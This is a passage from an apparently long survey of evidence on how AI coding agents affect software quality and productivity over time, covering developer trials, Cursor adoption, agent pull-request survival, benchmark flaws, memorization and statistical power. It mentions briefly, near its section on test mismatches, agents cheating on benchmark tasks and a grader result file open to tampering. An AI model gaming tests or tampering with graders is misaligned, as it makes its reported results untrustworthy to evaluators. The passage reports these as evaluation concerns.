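METR doesn't trust the size of these later effects, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

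METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are those where AI helps most, so the true speedup is probably larger than measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

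Other evidence suggests larger gains but is easier to misread. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the mistaken estimates in the first trial, gave the lowest figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Many agents wrote verbose code in SlopCodeBench, which is a reason to doubt that condition.

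Both trials measured how long a task took, but not whether using AI made the next task on the same code slower.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Nobody has randomly assigned whole projects to use an agent for a year, but some projects adopted one and similar projects didn't. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

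Suppose projects that adopt Cursor go from 100 code warnings to 150 on average, while similar projects without it go from 100 to 120 over the same months. The adopters would probably have gained about 20 warnings anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 30 warnings, not 50. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups had similar trends before the adoption.

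He and colleagues found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the adoption date. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity. They recorded each project's output and ran SonarQube on its code every month until August 2025. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The table shows the average change after adoption, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

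| Outcome | Effect of adopting Cursor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month after adoption, and commits rose by 55 percent that month and 15 percent in the second. Output then returned to about its usual level, but warnings and complexity stayed high for all six months that He and colleagues plotted.

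Much of the extra complexity comes from the extra code, since a larger program has more to understand. A second model by He and colleagues accounts for the size of the codebase and for how output and quality affect each other over time. In that model, Cursor raised complexity by about 9 percent and had no significant effect on warnings. This is the better estimate of how much more complex the code became for its size, but the 42 percent figure is closer to the increase that maintainers had to deal with.

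The second model links higher complexity to lower output in the following month, but the effect seems too small to explain why the projects slowed down again. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to triple to cancel the boost from Cursor, and the coefficients in their results imply that it would have to more than quadruple. They think that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In support of this, they found that output was still higher in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration. That is weak evidence, because a month with such an edit has at least one commit by definition and is probably busier than average.

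Other things could also affect these estimates:

- A team may adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large. The matching uses the project's past activity, so it can't account for plans.
- The configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, not how much the team used it. The estimated effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the file also made most of the commits.
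- The comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace. Among the adopters, 382 showed signs of possibly using another AI tool as well. The study therefore measures Cursor against ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not against programming without AI.
- Cursor itself changed. Its agent mode arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025, and the models behind it improved too. He and colleagues got similar results for projects that adopted it before and after those dates.

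Complexity changed in the same direction as in SlopCodeBench, but the typical project in this study is a small open-source one with three contributors and about 50 GitHub stars, rather than an agent working alone. A company that requires code review and keeps using the tool might see a longer boost and less added complexity.

### A million pull requests from agents

Studies of what agents contribute to public projects mostly rely on AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first release, which had more than 456,000 pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) present a later version in *AIDev*, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. This version covers five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

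Codex accounts for 87 percent of the pull requests in this dataset, so an average over all of them mainly describes Codex in the summer of 2025. The agents also get different work. In projects with at least 100 stars, 40 percent of Copilot's pull requests fix bugs, compared with 20 percent of Codex's, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign written issues to Copilot, which may be one reason for the difference. Maintainers may therefore accept more of one agent's work because its tasks were easier.

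The labels are also imperfect. AIDev recognises an agent by signs such as the account that opened the pull request, the name of the branch, or a line crediting Claude. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 325 merged pull requests labelled as an agent's work. The agent had made all the substantive code changes in 67 percent of the pull requests, a person had made some of the changes in 22 percent, and a person had made all of the changes in 6 percent. The rest were unclear. It is harder to check for AI-written code labelled as human, because a developer who pastes it in may leave no sign of it. Both kinds of mislabelling make agent code and human code look more alike than they are.

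### How long does agent-written code last?

If agents write poor code, maintainers might have to rewrite it soon after accepting it. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code changes, raised this concern early. According to Rahman and colleagues, it analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn, the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks of being written, was rising as AI assistants spread. The figures cover all code, not just AI-written code, so other changes in those years could have caused the rise. They also predate today's agents.

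Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on individual lines. They took 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests merged by the same 215 projects, and followed every added line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. They calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment after merging. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer.

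The ratio was 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines lasted somewhat longer. It was 0.76 for the four agents that usually work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex. For Devin, which works more independently, it was 0.95, which is not significantly different from 1.

These ratios weight every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the difference is no longer significant. Rahman and colleagues show why the choice matters with a hypothetical project that merges 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of human code that is soon modified is 91 percent when measured by lines but 1 percent when measured by pull requests.

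*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises the different conclusions other researchers have reached. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines outlast those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon code was changed, but more bug fixes in the agents' code. Rahman and colleagues analysed their own data in 88 ways to see how much the results depend on method.

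Code from supervised agents lasted as long as human code or longer in all 88 analyses, and an exception appeared only when blocks of code were tracked by line number. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When each line was treated as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code being modified sooner. But one commit can change thousands of lines, so the lines in a project are not independent. After accounting for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than when the labels were shuffled at random. No analysis found a difference within the same project.

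Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes was also fragile, because on this data it depended on how the researchers decided which commits were fixes. Labels based on keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human judgement, while labels from a language model agreed with it about as well as two people agree with each other.

Rahman and colleagues found that, whichever way they counted, people made most of the later changes to agents' code in these projects, at least until the end of 2025.

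I don't think long survival proves that code is good. A line may last because it is right, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Parnas's old programs were hard to change, but that didn't make them good. The survival data are still evidence against the idea that maintainers throw agents' code away soon after merging it.

### Do the defects get fixed?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual defects instead of lines. The researchers collected 302,579 commits that carry an AI tool's label, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran automatic code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a problem as new if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, and then looked for the same problem in the project's latest version.

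About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89 percent were code smells, such as an unused variable or code that silently ignores every error. These don't stop the program working but can make it harder to maintain. The rest were probable bugs and security risks. In one case, Devin added a call to Firecrawl, a tool that collects web pages, using a variable called `cache` that didn't exist. Any program that reached that line would crash, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

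In all, 22.7 percent of the problems were still there at the end. The share hardly depends on their age:

| Time since the problem appeared | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If these groups are otherwise similar, most of the problems that disappear do so within three months, and the remaining fifth or so tend to stay. Liu and colleagues also show that the number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026. It rose mostly because people were using these tools more, since about half of the commits date from the last three months.

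The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether AI-written code is worse in this respect. People also leave unused variables in their code. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems the checkers reported, about 14 percent were false alarms.

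The balance on code smells seems to conflict with the Cursor study, where warnings rose by 30 percent. But the two studies used different checkers, and Liu and colleagues looked only at labelled AI commits, while He and colleagues measured whole projects, including code that people wrote or that carried no label. The labelled commits are also newer on average, so better models may have helped. Neither study shows how much each of these differences contributed.

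Data from companies is less reassuring but harder to check. *Vibe Coding* reports figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Higher output alone would raise bugs per developer, but it wouldn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request.

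### Merging as a filter

Live projects look healthier than most of the chained benchmarks. One likely reason is that the survival studies include only code that a project accepted, and later work didn't have to build on unmerged code. In the projects Rahman and colleagues selected for *Will It Survive?*, maintainers had merged about half of the agents' pull requests (2,302 of 4,563), compared with three quarters of the human ones (2,386 of 3,132).

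A chained benchmark doesn't filter out faulty code before the agent builds on it. In SWE-Maintain, the agent had to build on its own earlier code even when that code failed its tests. In a real project, automatic tests would catch some of those failures, and reviewers like the maintainers in METR's study would catch others. Merged code is therefore closer to the repaired code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where repaired code did not make the next request more likely to fail.

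Differences between the projects suggest the same conclusion. Every project in the survival study had at least 500 stars and two contributors. Most of the projects that adopted Cursor were much smaller, and half had three contributors or fewer, so there may have been nobody else to review a change.

How well code review filters out mistakes depends on who reviews the code, and that is changing. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. The code in the survival study dates from before August 2025, so the study can't show whether automated reviewers let more mistakes through.

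## What can make a longitudinal result misleading?

Evaluators who build a chained benchmark choose the tasks and the starting code, which avoids much of the confounding in data from working projects, but their scores can still mislead. A faulty test or a memorized fix distorts chained and snapshot scores alike, and a chain can carry the error into later steps. Most chained benchmarks are also too small to detect a five-point difference for a single agent, and their chains are shorter and tidier than the history of most real projects.

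### When the tests and the instructions disagree

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that developers screening tasks from the original SWE-bench flagged 38.3 percent for vague or incomplete instructions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject a correct solution. The standard was strict because only the most severe of each task's three ratings counted. The figures describe the tasks before OpenAI filtered them down to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

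In one flagged task, the agent is given a bug report that scikit-learn ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the option is deprecated, using the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

Such faults multiply along a chain just as an agent's own failures do. If a share f of the steps have a test that no agent could pass from the instruction alone, and these faults occur independently, even a perfect agent can expect to solve at most (1 − f)ⁿ of the chains with n steps:

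| Share of steps with an impossible test | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 16% | 59% | 17% | 3% |

The last row uses the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's 2026 audit found seriously flawed, although agents can pass some of these tasks by guessing or from memory.

Mismatches can also bias a comparison between developer history and agent history. The developers' code already contains the names and messages that later tests check for. An agent's code may do the same job under another name and fail those tests, which then looks like harm from inherited code. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in ChainSWE may have this cause. Tests that are too weak can cause a failure to be recorded at the wrong step. If an incomplete change passes at step 2 and causes the agent to fail at step 4, the score records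 the failure at step 4.

The best remedy is to build the instruction and the tests from one specification, as Zeng and colleagues did for Multi-step SWE. For migrations, they used recordings of the original program's behavior. Most of their tests interact with the program only through an interface that the instruction describes, and experienced engineers compared every instruction with its tests.

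Reviewing the tests afterwards seems less reliable. Pan and colleagues had two language models and two outside reviewers check that each hidden test matched a stated requirement, and the reviewers changed none of the 300 instructions. Yet about a quarter of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched parameters, so the checks may have missed some unstated details.

A stricter check is to write a new solution without seeing the original. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) combined this check with audits by agents and engineers, and repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. OpenAI had judged about half that share broken, but the 480 may include tasks whose only problem was that agents could cheat on them. Evaluators also need to protect the grader from tampering. In an early version of one Multi-step SWE task, a background process could overwrite the result file.

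### Training on a project's future

A model's training data may include the later commits of a well-known project. In a snapshot task, those commits can reveal the fix. In a chain, they can also reveal the later requests, so an agent might design version 1 around a feature that nobody has asked for yet.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much familiarity helps. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' own files, functions and classes, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug, all without changing what the programs did.

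| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |

A fourth model lost 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks that the researchers had picked for showing the strongest signs of memorization. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little difference.

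Some of the drop may have nothing to do with memory. For example, the disguise can turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, which would also confuse a reader who had never seen Django. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3 percent both with and without the disguise. But 17.3 percent is only 19 tasks, and a drop of the same proportion as before would have meant solving only four or five fewer. The check can't rule out that the new names made the tasks harder.

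Comparisons of older and newer tasks give mixed results. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro resolved more kernel crashes that developers had fixed before its training cut-off than crashes they fixed afterward, and its patches for the older crashes more often resembled the developers' own. In *DoGBench* (2026), four documentation-writing agents scored 0.3 to 3.7 points lower on tasks from after their cut-off dates, but every confidence interval for the difference included zero. In ChainSWE, the seven models, when starting from correct code, fixed 46.7 percent of bugs reported within a year of the model's release and 65.9 percent of those reported more than four years before it, though the oldest bugs may also be easier to fix.

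Agents can copy existing code even when they are asked to build a program from scratch. *E2E-SWE* (2026) checked agents' code for 12-token sequences that also appeared in the public repositories behind its 186 tasks. For 30 tasks, more than half of the sequences in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original repository.

Memorization could also make inherited code look more harmful than it is, because models may have seen the developers' version in training but not the agent's. Pan and colleagues point out that memorization should also give models an advantage on the developers' version when the agent's code passes all earlier tests, but they found no gap in that case.

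The test environment may also contain the answers. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found later commits in the public environments of SWE-bench Pro, and removing them lowered three models' scores by 3.3 to 6.9 points. A chained benchmark also has to remove the commits used to build every later step.

### Fresh, hand-written and private tasks

Evaluators have three main ways to avoid memorized solutions:

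| Source of tasks | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recent issues, as in SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live | Real changes made after the model's training data ends | Few tasks at a time, and they soon become old |
| Hand-written tasks | No published solution at first | Expensive to write, and exposed once published |
| Private repositories | The model is unlikely to have seen the code or the fix | Outsiders can't check the tests |

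SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live collect new issues automatically, but the age of each task relative to the model matters, not which collection it comes from. Although ChainSWE takes 81 of its 100 chains from these collections and their successor, its bugs date from April 2019 to August 2025, so many are older than the models it tested.

Chains are especially hard to keep fresh because a project needs time to produce one. The start and goal commits in SWE-CI are 233 days apart on average. An evaluator who wants a chain that long to fall entirely after a model's training has to wait about eight months, and by then its developer may have replaced the model.

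Hand-written task chains, such as those in SlopCodeBench and EvoCode-Bench, avoid the wait. DeepSWE, a snapshot benchmark described in *DeltaSelect* (2026), also uses original tasks. Writing new instructions for existing changes, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) does, takes less work. The original code is still public, but a check of successful solutions found little overlap with the developers' changes.

OpenAI favours privately written tasks. A lower score on private code doesn't measure memorization by itself, though, because private projects may also be harder.

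### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two harnesses, with two settings for randomness. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Lowering the randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because servers don't always do the arithmetic in the same way.

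Small differences early in a run can change the outcome. In one Django task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file and the other a whole folder, and only the run that searched the folder fixed the problem.

Results for individual tasks vary much more than the total score, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5 percent of web development tasks switched between passing and failing when one model repeated them, and 12.7 percent did when another model repeated them. The figure for repeated runs of Qwen Code was 12.3 percent.

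Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more but did not test this. *EvoWeb* (2026) provides some evidence from chains of ten requests on 32 web applications. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The average grades of the last two differed by 0.001, so the benchmark can't rank them. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and they don't show how much the results depend on the choice of applications.

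A team that tests agents on a single task of its own needs many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six combinations of model and harness 52 times each on improving a program that predicts flight delays. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. However, keeping the best of three valid attempts reliably produced a better program, so a few attempts can be enough to get a good result even when they are too few to show which agent is better.

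Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent on all 500 tasks, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. But repeating the same tasks reduces only run-to-run noise, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other projects.

### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 5-point drop in an agent's success rate caused by building on its own code. The agent attempts each step from developer history and from agent history, and the two results differ in 20 percent of pairs. (In SWE-Maintain, they differed in 20.6 percent of pairs when all earlier tests had to pass.) A 5-point drop then means that the agent solves 12.5 percent of the steps only from developer history and 7.5 percent only from agent history.

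Each pair counts as −1, 0 or +1, and the paired difference averages −0.05. Its variance is the share of unequal pairs minus the square of the average:

variance = 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975

The number of pairs needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 620

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 5-point difference.

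This assumes the pairs are independent, but steps from the same repository tend to have similar results. With m pairs per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four pairs per repository and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which raises the requirement to about 990 pairs from nearly 250 repositories.

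Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest difference that a benchmark of a given size would detect 80 percent of the time. The table assumes that one agent makes one attempt per condition and that the two results differ in 20 percent of pairs. It excludes the first step of each chain, where both attempts start from the same code.

| Benchmark | Pairs per agent | Independent pairs | Four pairs per repository, correlation 0.2 |
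|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-STEPS, 15-chain subset | 65 | 15 points | 18 points |
| SWE-Maintain | 200 | 9 points | 11 points |
| ChainSWE | 204 | 9 points | 11 points |
| CodeThread, tasks shared by all four models | 406 | 6 points | 8 points |

ChainSWE is large enough to detect the 22-point drop that Jin and colleagues report. In SWE-Maintain, most of the ten combinations of system and model lost less than 9 points on the new task, so their individual results are uncertain. Pan and colleagues get a much more precise average by pooling all ten, but this adds no new projects because each combination attempted the same 200 steps. BOBA has enough steps to detect smaller differences, with 280 chains of 20 requests each.

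The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption and may be too high, because Pan and colleagues' confidence interval for the stricter measure is only about a tenth wider than it would be if the pairs were independent. The true requirement may therefore lie between 620 and 990. Evaluators can also lower the requirement by averaging several attempts at each step, because chance probably causes many of the unequal pairs.

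### Which changes get into a chain?

Even a large benchmark can give a misleading result if its chains are unusual. Pan and colleagues excluded repositories with more than 150,000 lines of Python. They also excluded commits that only reorganised code, only updated dependencies or mixed several changes, and then kept only chains they could certify by replaying the developers' patches. These rules make failures easier to trace to the agent, but they favour small, self-contained changes.

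Pan and colleagues also simplified the developers' side of the comparison. Before 139 of the 200 later steps, they left out between 1 and 316 intermediate commits, which may have included work that made the code easier to extend. If so, SWE-Maintain understates the advantage of building on a well-kept project.

Selecting chains by difficulty can inflate the average drop in performance when an agent works from its own earlier code instead of correct code. ChainSWE leaves out chains that proved too hard for a reference model. An agent that can't fix a bug even from correct code can't do worse from its own, so including those chains would make the average drop smaller. Evaluators can reveal this effect by reporting how many chains each filter removed and running a sample of the rejected ones.

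A few projects can also dominate the results. One library, sqlglot, supplies 12 of ChainSWE's 100 chains and accounted for most of the drop in the smaller SWE-STEPS experiment. Because they share this library, the two benchmarks are less independent than they seem. Reporting the result without the largest project, or giving every repository equal weight, would show how much the result depends on that project.

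The chains in SWE-Maintain, and nearly all of those in ChainSWE, have three steps, which is too few to show whether damage levels off or keeps growing over dozens of changes. SWE-Maintain, ChainSWE, SWE-CI and SWE-STEPS also use only Python. In Rust or Java, the compiler would have reported the undefined name that broke the parse_crontab chain before anyone ran the program. Most of the repositories in SWE-Maintain are tiny compared with the million-line projects in METR's first trial.

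These benchmarks also lack the code review that many real projects use to filter changes. An evaluator could add a condition in which a reviewer or a visible test suite sends faulty changes back to the agent. Pan and colleagues did not test agents that build on another agent's work or on a mix of human and agent changes, which is common in real projects.

### What longer chains cost

Longer chains would be more realistic, but they need more steps for the same precision. Suppose each repository supplies one ten-step chain, with nine pairs after the first step. If the correlation is still 0.2, the number of pairs required grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, to about 1,610 pairs from 180 chains. Running every step in both conditions takes about 3,600 attempts.

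GPT-5.5 cost about $2 per bug in ChainSWE when it kept every message within a task. At that rate, evaluating one agent would cost roughly $7,000, or about $21,000 with three runs per condition. Larger requests also take much longer. Multi-step SWE allows two to four hours per step, so a ten-step chain could take 20 to 40 hours.

Suitable chains are also scarce. Jin and colleagues searched six existing benchmarks and found no usable chain longer than five bugs. Writing longer ones by hand takes expert time, since every step needs an instruction, tests and a reference solution that fit all the earlier steps.

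Evaluators can save money by running the reset baseline at only a few positions, such as the second, fifth and tenth steps. These baseline runs can happen at the same time, but the agent still has to work through the whole chain in order on its own code.
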